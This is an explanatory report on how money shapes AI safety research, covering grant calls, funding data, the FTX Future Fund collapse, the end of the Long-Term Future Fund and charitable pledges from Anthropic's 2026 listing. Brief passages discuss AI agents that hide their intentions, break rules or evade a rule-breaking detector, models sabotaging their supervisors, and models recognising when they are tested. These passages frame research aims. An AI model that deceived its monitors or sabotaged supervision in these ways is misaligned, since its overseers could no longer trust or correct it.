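Money can't replace access to a company's models, and companies that give academics access often require them to get approval before publishing. Funders can try to ease these restrictions. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, another Open Philanthropy call, aimed in part to improve outside access to models.

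Funding's influence is hardest to measure when it leads researchers to avoid saying or studying something. Former OpenAI employees who feared losing their shares spoke to a reporter anonymously, so there is some record of their fear. When a researcher decides not to run an experiment because it could be awkward for a funder, there is no record to count.

### One project described to three funders

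An invented example shows how a project can change without anyone being dishonest. Two researchers want to find a signal inside a coding agent that switches on when the agent represents its own action as breaking a rule. They need $600,000 for 18 months of work and write to a philanthropist, a ministry and an AI company.

| | Philanthropist | Ministry | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promised result** | Evidence on whether the signal would expose a model that hides its intentions | A test that officials can run before a hospital or bank adopts an agent | A monitor that runs while customers use the product |
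| **Models studied** | Open models, some trained to conceal what they are doing | Several agents already on sale | The company's newest model |
| **Measure of success** | The signal still works on models trained in other ways | Two laboratories get the same score for the same agent | Few false alarms and little extra computing |
| **What comes out** | A paper and free code | A written procedure and a public report | Working software, perhaps never published |

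The first year would be much the same for all three funders. Suppose the researchers end it with a detector that catches 95% of violations and falsely flags 1% of innocent tasks. The philanthropist would be delighted, and would want them to spend the last six months testing whether it works on a model trained to evade it. The ministry would want other laboratories to repeat the test.

If agents break a rule in one task out of 1,000, then 100,000 tasks contain 100 violations. The detector catches 95 of them but also raises 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms are wrong. The company would want the researchers to spend their last six months reducing the false alarms. The researchers might then build a much better product without learning whether a deceptive model could fool it.

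Funders' calls for proposals differ in the risks they emphasise. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* listed model transparency as a research area in its own right, and its guide said that, for rule-breaking, Open Philanthropy cared more about accidents than about attackers. The British institute's Challenge Fund asked for work on misuse and other threats to national security. A researcher studying a single weakness in a model would have good reason to emphasise accidents to Open Philanthropy and criminals to the Challenge Fund.

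### When evaluation took two thirds of the money

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a forum post written in late 2024, gives the best-known figures on how a funder's money shifted. Its author spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's published grants by subject, mostly from their names. About $19 million of the $28 million in technical grants in 2024, or 68%, went to evaluation and benchmarks. Grants for everything else fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years.

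The size of the drop is uncertain because two months of the year remained and Open Philanthropy hadn't yet published some grants it had approved. It has estimated its technical spending for 2024 at about $50 million. Evaluation's share of that was somewhere between about 38%, if all the missing money went to other subjects, and about 82%, if it all went to evaluation.

The reason Open Philanthropy's spending changed is clearer than the exact share that went to evaluations. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for benchmarks that test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. Open Philanthropy chose that subject, so the change resulted from its own decision.

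The researchers may not have changed direction. defun (2024) objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two of the grants went to professors who were already developing agents. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a benchmark on software engineering. People who build agents need to measure their progress, so they might well have made such a benchmark without the grant, and it might also help them build more capable agents. As Myers found in biomedicine, researchers are much more likely to answer a funding call that is close to their previous work.

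Open Philanthropy justified these grants by arguing that alarming test results could persuade companies and governments to adopt expensive safeguards. The forum analysis raised the concern that the field would learn exactly when dangerous systems arrived and do nothing about it. Both are guesses about how people will react to bad news, and neither depends on how good the benchmarks are.

A shortage of staff may explain part of the concentration. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the funder had too few people to make technical grants and had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. A narrow call brings in many similar proposals, which a small team can compare more easily than proposals on 20 unrelated subjects. Open Philanthropy may therefore have spent so much on evaluation partly because evaluation was easier to fund. Its next large call, a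 few months later, covered 21 areas.

### Whether money leads or follows

A dataset compiled in 2026 covers a longer period, from 2005 to June 2026. It contains 323 events, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations, sorted into 18 research directions. Its compiler also counted preprints that matched keywords for each subject and compared them with grants. Interpretability had 37 times as many papers as its $1.04 million in grants would predict at the field's average rate of papers per dollar. Governance had fewer papers than its grants would predict.

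The interpretability figure of 37 is much too high. Open Philanthropy's $2.6 million grant to EleutherAI for interpretability is larger than the dataset's total for the subject, and adding that grant would reduce the figure to about 11. The comparison also omits the salaries of researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who wrote many of the best-known interpretability papers.

The $96.7 million figure for evaluation overcounts some funding and undercounts other funding. More than half of it is the budgets of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, which also do other work. But it includes only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, although the forum analysis found about $19 million in 2024 alone.

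The order of events in particular subjects is more informative than these ratios:

- In evaluation, researchers moved first. ARC Evals, now METR, started in 2022 and Apollo Research in 2023, while the dataset records no specific grants for evaluation before 2024.
- In AI control, money came first. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, but Redwood had a formal agenda for control only by 2023. The funder had paid for a group of researchers who then found the subject themselves.
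- RLHF grew without any specific grants in the dataset. The number of matching papers rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because companies use the method to train their products.
- MIRI gave up technical research for communications and policy in 2024. It had received almost $20 million from two donors in 2021, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason.

These cases don't support a general rule that research topics follow funding. They also come from a dataset whose compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than earlier ones and broadened the keyword searches while building it. The rise in RLHF papers is too large for these changes in searching to explain, but small differences between subjects mean little.

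### What companies and universities publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared research published by five AI companies and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025. They found that the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release, while research on bias came almost entirely from universities.

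The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI. They divided each paper's credit by its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with any of these subjects. The percentages below divide the study's counts by each group's total output:

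| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
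| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Companies devote about twice the share of their papers to accuracy that universities do, but only about a third of the share to misinformation. Commercial incentives could plausibly explain both differences, because a company loses customers when its models invent facts, while misinformation mostly harms other people.

They don't explain the low totals well, because universities hardly study these subjects either. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to classify the papers on testing. The models classified only 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with systems in use, and the proportion was similar for companies and universities. Academics may lack the records of real conversations that such research needs, and they may also prefer problems they can solve with a public dataset. If the reason is lack of access, a grant alone won't help much, but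 it might if researchers find the work less interesting.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts extinction ahead of present harms, but their data can't separate the effect of incentives from that of researchers' beliefs. Their keywords are also narrow. For medicine they searched for words like "hospital" and "clinician", so they could have missed a paper that mentioned only patients. Companies also study how people use their products and change their models in response, but they have obvious reasons not to publish everything they find.

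### When safety scores follow capability

A funder also needs to know whether a successful project improved safety or just produced a better model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this for the safety benchmarks popular at the time. They gave each model a general capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed:

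| Safety test | What it was meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of AI on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
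| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first four safety tests behaved like additional capability tests. A company could improve its scores on them by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety. But stronger models were worse at avoiding sycophancy, so someone has to work on that problem deliberately.

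Suppose each extra point of capability normally adds 4 points on an honesty test. A research group reports a gain of 10 points on the test, but its new model is also 2 points more capable. The added capability would normally account for 8 of the 10 points, so a funder should credit the group with 2.

Ren and colleagues go too far when they suggest that preference alignment may not be a distinct safety problem because its benchmarks track capability. A funder can't tell from a correlation across different models whether a particular technique works. In the paper's own example, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, correlates 95.5% with accuracy across models, yet researchers can sensibly use it to compare two methods on the same model. The sample of 26 models is also small. By a standard approximation, the 62% correlation found for Chatbot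 Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, is compatible with anything from about 31% to 81%.

The study has no data on who paid for the benchmarks, so it can't show that funding made capability-related tests popular. Everyone involved had some reason to like these tests. Researchers could report rising scores, companies could count work they were already doing as safety, and funders could see results. Most of the researchers who wrote the study worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has received Open Philanthropy grants and has its own interest in how funders define the field.

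Open Philanthropy's 2025 call addressed part of the problem, though it may not have been a response to this paper. Open Philanthropy excluded simple mistakes because it expected them to disappear as models became more capable. It also wanted new tests to measure how much a safety method damaged a model's general abilities. For methods of supervising stronger models, it suggested experiments in which the models try to sabotage their supervisors, because accuracy on difficult questions doesn't show whether supervision would withstand sabotage.

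The 2024 correlations shouldn't be applied to today's models without repeating the calculation. If safety scores now rise with capability, more capable models may be safer, or they may only be better at recognising a test.

### Research that needs people

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about studies with human participants. In every discipline, the respondents thought such studies deserved more of their time than they currently gave them. They rated what held them back from 0, no effect, to 4, a large effect:

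| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Difficulty finding participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Preference not to do this kind of research | 1.3 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

The amount of money available therefore seems to affect what gets studied more than preferences about topics do. One interviewee had fully planned a neuroscience study of how people work with AI, then lost a major grant. The study would have cost $300,000, and no cheaper version replaced it. Another interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. If a funder offered every project $50,000, that would more than cover the computational paper but would not make the neuroscience study possible, even if the funder had no preference between them.

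Researchers' interests also affect what gets studied. Respondents with a social science approach rated studies with people 0.74 points more useful than automated methods for serious, current risks. The difference was 0.32 points smaller for technical researchers, leaving 0.42 in favour of studying people. The preference for studying people was also 0.38 points weaker for low risks and 0.33 points weaker for future ones, so the model implies that technical researchers would prefer automated methods for risks that are both low and in the future. One theoretical researcher avoided human studies because she thought colleagues would dismiss her as a woman doing "'woman' research", a worry that a grant wouldn't have removed.

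Bo and colleagues argue that technical wording in grant calls discourages researchers from even writing proposals to study people. They cite OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the British government's Alignment Project. Their interpretation is plausible, but the survey didn't measure this effect. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen funders become more open to social research. The Alignment Project also funded economists, although their work on incentives doesn't necessarily require human participants.

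A funder could cheaply test the claim that the wording of calls discourages studies with human participants. It could split university departments into two groups and send both a call for "methods to detect manipulation by AI", adding the sentence "studies with human participants are welcome" for the second group only. If the second group sent many more proposals for such studies, wording would be an obstacle. If the numbers were similar, the funder would do better to offer larger grants or help applicants find collaborators.

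A lack of collaborators from other fields may seriously limit what gets studied. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of the collaborations in their network of authors stayed within either safety or ethics, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. A computer scientist who knows nobody with experience of human studies will probably propose another benchmark, even if the funder invites human studies. Separate funding, conferences and friendships may all have helped to create this division, and co-authorship records can't separate their effects.

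The people in Bo's survey weren't typical of the field. The researchers recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics together, and the interviewees had volunteered to talk about human research. Critics of such research are probably underrepresented, so the survey may overstate the importance of financial obstacles relative to others.

### Company money and academic conclusions

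Money might affect what researchers conclude as well as what they study. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares large technology companies' influence on universities with the tobacco industry's. The comparison is a good reason to ask professors about their income, but a professor's financial ties don't show that the money changed their research, because a company may pay people whose work it already likes. That could still distort the field, since those people can hire more students and publish more papers.

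Some of Bo's interviewees distrusted research from AI companies. A policy manager at a nonprofit pointed out that companies benefit if their models look robust, and that outsiders tend to believe them because they employ good scientists. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers received an average of 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Even after allowing for subject, company papers were several times as likely to be among the most-cited 1%. Academics may therefore follow a company's choice of problems without taking its money. But companies have better models and more computing power, so some of their papers may be cited more because they are more useful.

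Critics of company research have interests too. *Real-World Gaps* received money from the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Its researchers work for a project on AI disclosure and would benefit from the access to company data they recommend. Bo and colleagues all have experience of human research and want funders to spend more on it. Both teams disclose these interests. Philanthropists can also have conflicts of interest, particularly when their wealth comes from AI companies.

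A better test of influence would be to follow academics before and after their first company grant, much as Azoulay and colleagues followed HHMI's scientists. If their subjects or conclusions changed more than those of similar researchers without company money, the grant would be a likely cause. If they had already held the same views for years before the grant, the company probably chose them for those views.

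## How research groups keep their funding from year to year

A nonprofit research group has to replace the income from each grant when the grant ends. Managers usually start by adding up the coming year's costs, mostly salaries, computing and rent, and subtracting what funders have already promised. Until they raise the rest, they don't know how many people they can afford to hire.

Research groups need to apply for new funding long before their current funding runs out. An ordinary grant from Coefficient Giving can take about four months from application to payment, so a group whose money runs out at the end of December should apply by late August. A full round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund can take eight months, so the same group should apply for that by the end of April.

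Renewals depend heavily on what the group has achieved. A group that applies four months before the end of a one-year grant has only eight months of work to show, and it may have spent the first few hiring.

Most groups keep a reserve in case a grant arrives late or not at all. They can't always use all of it, because a funder may have given some of the money for a particular project.

### Calculating runway

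An organisation's runway is how long it can operate on the money it already has. If some income is still coming in, the formula is

runway in months = usable reserve ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

Suppose a group spends $250,000 a month and receives the same amount, 70% of it from one funder. It has $1.05 million in reserve, enough for 4.2 months of spending. If that funder leaves, monthly income falls to $75,000.

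| What happens next | Monthly shortfall | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| The group keeps spending as before | $175,000 | 6 months |
| It cuts spending by 30% immediately | $100,000 | 10.5 months |
| It makes the same cut after three months | $175,000, then $100,000 | 8.3 months |
| It keeps spending, but $350,000 of the reserve belongs to a project it can't use it for | $175,000 | 4 months |

If income matched spending before the loss, the number of months the reserve will last is its size in months of spending divided by the share of income lost. Here that is 4.2 ÷ 0.7 = 6 months. If the largest funder had provided only 30% of income, the reserve would have lasted 4.2 ÷ 0.3 = 14 months.

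A group with six months of money left has time to get an ordinary grant from Coefficient Giving if it applies at once and succeeds, but it may not have time to get a complex one. Employees can work this out too, and some will take other jobs well before the money runs out. Cutting spending early makes the money last longer, but the group may lose the people whose work would have persuaded a new funder.

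### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In 2022 many groups lost a funder, the FTX Future Fund, within days. The fund belonged to the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and most of its money came from the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. When the fund launched that February, it planned to give away at least $100 million within the year, and possibly as much as $1 billion.

The fund received about 1,700 applications in three weeks and approved 69 of them, for $27 million. It also gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and typically reviewed their choices within 72 hours. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, including 76 in AI worth $20 million. *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI* lists $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center among the fund's AI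 safety grants.

The FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022. In an open letter quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. According to an unnamed source in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*, about $90 million in promised grants would never be paid.

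Korbinian Kettnaker started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October, relying on a $158,000 grant for his fees and living costs. The money hadn't arrived by November. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source, and he left the next day, according to Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*.

Under American bankruptcy law, a court could order grantees to return payments made in the 90 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy, a period that began on 13 August. The health nonprofit 1Day Sooner had received $350,000 in August and left it unspent while it waited to see what would happen. It had already spent an earlier $25,000 from one of the bankrupt FTX companies.

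In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received payments from those companies to return them by the end of the month, and threatened legal action against those who refused. Its statement didn't name the Future Fund. Mark Felger, a lawyer, had heard from about a dozen recipients of Future Fund grants worth $100,000 to $2 million. He told Howcroft in April that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, but that FTX had two years from the bankruptcy to make a claim. A cautious group might therefore have left the money untouched until November 2024, in which case the grant would not have extended its runway in the meantime.

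Two organisations turned the fund down. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, rejected $7.5 million while checking the offer, and the research organisation MITRE declined $485,000. Neither explained why. Ridge Barker, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg News, argued that nonprofits couldn't be expected to find a fraud that large professional investors had missed. He is probably right, so checking a donor's finances is only a partial defence.

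Grantees also had trouble replacing the money because they all needed it at once. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees the Future Fund hadn't paid and from those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it offered no guarantee of funding and warned that the standard for funding would probably rise.

Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for work on the long-term future, including AI safety, while it worked out how to choose among many more applicants with less capital. It kept its existing commitments and still considered urgent cases. It hoped to finish in about a month, but the pause lasted about eleven weeks, until *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) announced its end. Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees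 change careers, and made separate grants to organisations.

The runway formula assumes that a group's other income stays the same after one funder leaves. The FTX case shows why that can be too optimistic. A manager preparing for a similar collapse should avoid hiring based on money that has been promised but not paid, and should assume that the remaining funders will be slower and more selective than usual.

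### Dependence on Good Ventures

Donor concentration is the share of an organisation's or a field's income that comes from its largest funder. By the count given earlier, Coefficient Giving still provides more than half of the field's philanthropic money in 2026, and most of what it gives comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. A single group can depend on Good Ventures much more than the field does.

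Good Ventures doesn't support everything that Coefficient's staff would like to fund. It has said that it isn't the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and in 2024 it chose not to start funding research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. Because Good Ventures provides so much of the money, groups working on a topic it declines can struggle to find any funding.

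In October 2025, Coefficient Giving itself argued against this dependence on its funding in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. It said that policy groups need donors who suit their audience, so a conservative group benefits from conservative donors and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. It also said that other funders can make up for its mistakes. It admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been supporting such research independently.

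Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their income to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. An outside donation can therefore increase a group's income by more than the amount donated. If a group accepts at most half its income from Good Ventures, every extra dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from the foundation. With a limit of 40%, it can accept another 67 cents (0.4 ÷ 0.6).

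The same rule makes losses larger. If that group's other donors withdraw $300,000, it must either give up $300,000 from Good Ventures or break its limit when it most needs the money. A sensible group would allow itself an exception for a year or two.

In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient, replied to critics of the funder's choices. He wrote that it rejects the vast majority of opportunities for many different reasons, and that outsiders usually guess the reasons wrong. Often, he said, the work is good but another funder would suit it better. He added that his organisation advised more than 20 other philanthropists and in the past year had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money to work on global catastrophic risks.

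He also denied that grantees had to agree with the funder. The funder had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with basic assumptions behind its work, and several grantees regularly criticised AI companies.

One critic replied that the other donors were too small to make much difference, and estimated that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, especially for his own team. They also disagreed about right-of-centre policy work. Muehlhauser thought it lacked good proposals rather than money, since other donors had millions of dollars available. The critic thought the foundation's reluctance had discouraged people from making proposals.

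Both could be true, because a founder who expects a rejection may never apply. Muehlhauser's confirmation of the restriction was the most useful part of the exchange for anyone planning a career or a new organisation. A funder that rejects a whole category of work can save people months by saying so, even if the boundary is a little vague.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

A grantmaker can also fail its applicants even when it has money. The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 and made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Many went to individuals and new projects too small for a large foundation to investigate. Its managers mostly worked part-time so that they could also do the kind of work they funded.

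By April 2026 this arrangement was in trouble. Loïc Watine, the new director of EA Funds, which ran it, admitted in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* that some applicants had waited too long for decisions and that fundraising had been too limited. He said that the Long-Term Future Fund remained active and that he was looking for a full-time leader for it.

In August the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) decided to close it. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and his colleagues had found other work they considered more valuable. He also doubted that full-time grantmakers could understand a field deeply enough to notice important ideas that others had missed. And over time he had started to avoid some of the grants he most wanted to make, such as those to individuals, companies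 and groups close to political advocacy, because they created legal or reputational risks for the fund's parent charity.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and much of that went through Lightcone Commons, the new shared grant round. The other $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and usually gives less than $150,000. Applicants who had agreed to let the fund share their proposals didn't have to apply again to Lightcone Commons.

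The closure was fairly orderly, and other funders now make more small grants than they did in 2017. Applicants still faced delays while the new team settled in. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* warned that responses would be slower during the fund's first few months.

Donors also had to start again. Giving What We Can is a charity that advises people on where to give. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity couldn't apply its favourable evaluation of the old fund to one with a new team and a different scope. Longview Philanthropy was also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, so Giving What We Can had to replace two recommended funds at once.

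### Ways to depend less on one funder

A research group can protect its funding by having several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. Its main supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the AI Safety Fund. The group argues in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that this variety will help it survive changes in the funding environment and keep its research independent.

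FAR.AI may be less financially secure than the list of its funders suggests, because a group with five funders can still get most of its income from one of them. The announcement gives no breakdown of the $30 million, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation of $919,000 would be only about 3% of it. CSET has received money from Coefficient, so those two supporters aren't fully independent.

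FAR.AI also plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. At the $240,000 to $500,000 per researcher estimated earlier, 30 researchers would cost $7.2 million to $15 million a year, so $30 million would last two to four years, not counting fellowships and events. The same money would pay for 15 researchers for twice as long. Growth may still be the better choice if the research is urgent, but it reduces the security that the extra funders provided.

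Multi-year grants reduce how often a group has to seek renewal. Epoch AI's latest grant from Coefficient lets it offer staff three years of work instead of one. The risk is that when the grant ends, few other philanthropists could pay enough to keep Epoch at its new size. A longer grant can therefore increase dependence on the funder that made it. Epoch could reduce the risk by starting to look for other donors in the first year and by keeping some of its expansion temporary.

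An endowment would remove the need for renewals. A group that spends 4% of its investments each year needs $75 million to support a $3 million budget permanently. The $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute is probably the nearest example in AI safety, since at that rate it could have supported about $27 million of spending a year.

But even if it earned no return, $75 million would pay for the $3 million-a-year group for 25 years. A funder who expects AI to transform the world within a decade has little reason to tie up so much money for the years after that. An endowed group can also keep going long after its ideas have stopped being useful.

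Universities can offer permanent posts without a donor's endowment. Percy Liang, a Stanford professor, created Cybench, a set of tests for AI hacking ability, with a grant from Coefficient. If such a grant ends, a tenured professor usually keeps their job and can look for another grant. Students and junior researchers may not have that security, as Kettnaker found at Cambridge. Professors also have to teach, and a university may not be able to afford the computing that some experiments need.

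Government contracts, such as those the European Commission offered for its AI Office, can bring in money that doesn't depend on philanthropists. But they leave little room for open-ended research. Like grants, they also end, and changes in public budgets can affect whether another contract follows.

A group that is good at testing AI models could earn enough from AI companies to support its other research, but it might need to sell many tests. If it charged $250,000 for a test that cost $200,000 to carry out, it would need to sell 20 tests a year to pay for $1 million of its own research. That is a lot for a market with only a few large customers, and they can stop buying without warning. For example, Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models in the summer of 2026 after the incidents described earlier.

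A tester who needs repeat business from a company also has a reason to judge it leniently. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 14 specialists about ways to detect AI systems operating outside human control. It concludes that lasting funding from outside the industry would do more for independent monitoring than any other structural change. The paper's own proposal needs such funding, so it isn't a neutral source, but the argument is sound, because someone who monitors a company for dangerous failures shouldn't need its approval to stay in business.

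Finally, a group can become a company and raise money from investors. Theorem started as a research nonprofit with support from Open Philanthropy. It is now a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator and develops tools that help prove that AI-written code is correct. This work suits a company because programmers already want reliable code, and the same tools might also make more powerful AI systems safer.

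But investors expect a return, and Theorem may have to choose customers' needs over safety problems that nobody will pay to solve. A start-up can run out of money just as a nonprofit can. A group that studies whether a future system would accept correction may have no product to sell. It can sell some consulting or testing, but it will still need donors or a university for most of its income.

### Short grants and careers

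Short grants are risky for individual researchers because each renewal is another chance to lose funding. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, a researcher on one-year grants has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting the four renewals needed to work for five years. With grants of two and a half years, the researcher needs one renewal, so the chance is 80%.

Evidence about how researchers respond to this risk comes mostly from funders and individual cases. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* claims that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a more secure job instead, and that months of uncertain fundraising discourage people from starting organisations. Both claims are plausible, but the fund made them while asking for donations to solve this problem, and it didn't say how many people had left the field.

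A PhD can provide several years of income and training, and the student may return to AI safety as a better researcher. The field probably loses more from people with family responsibilities or little savings who never apply for funding and so don't appear in any funder's records.

Funders could reduce the risk without making every grant longer by offering a smaller version of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's parting support for its scientists, such as six months' pay. If a funder spent $10 million a year on salaries and ended a fifth of its grants each year, six months' pay would cost about $1 million a year. Researchers would have time to finish their work and find another job, and the funder might find it easier to end a grant that wasn't going well.

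## Funding that depends on the value of AI companies

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its founders and employees have promised much of their new wealth to charity. The shares sold for $83 each. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, that price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it may still have to issue. The shares that already existed, about 13.2 billion according to the German article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), were worth $1.1 trillion.

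### What the shareholders have promised

Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. It could give to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or fund efforts to deal with AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic has ruled out using it for lobbying or political donations.

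The stake is nearly 850 million shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch. It was worth about $70.6 billion at the listing price. The board can choose to add another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by half, first at $124.50 a share, according to UA.News. The shares last traded at $126 on 4 December, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. At that price, another 2% would be worth about $43 billion.

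Anthropic's seven co-founders have also said they will give away 80% of their equity, although the pledge isn't binding. The pledged equity was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that matches their gifts of shares. The company gives three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer staff. It has set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion.

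These promises add up to roughly $249 billion at the listing price, about 135 times what philanthropic funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026. But none of the money has to go to AI safety. Anthropic's main example of how the fund might be used concerns jobs, and it has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers. The founders and employees can choose their own causes. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that AI safety and groups associated with effective altruism will receive substantial donations, but a lot of that money could go to malaria nets and animal welfare campaigns.

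The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a similar fortune. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It planned to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. Manifund expects $250 million to go to AI safety, which is only about 0.2% of the value of the foundation's stake.

Forecasts of the total are rough. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected roughly $40 billion a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger's figure came from a model and depended on both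 Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

If 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, it would be $1.85 billion a year, as much as funders expected to give in 2026. If 1% did, it would be $370 million, slightly more than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed to AI safety in 2025. Nobody has good evidence for which percentage is more likely, and the percentage affects the result more than whether the total is $37 billion or $40 billion.

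### From a pledged share to a research grant

Suppose an early Anthropic employee has pledged 10,000 shares and qualifies for the three-for-one match. The company would add 30,000, so charities could expect 40,000 shares, worth $3.32 million at the listing price.

She can't give most of her shares away immediately because of the lock-up, an agreement that stops existing shareholders from selling for a set time after a listing. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most employees must commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale, and many must do so 60 days ahead.

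KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Founders have to wait longer, until after the results for the third quarter of 2027 or 365 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. But they can transfer up to 29% of their holdings about six months earlier.

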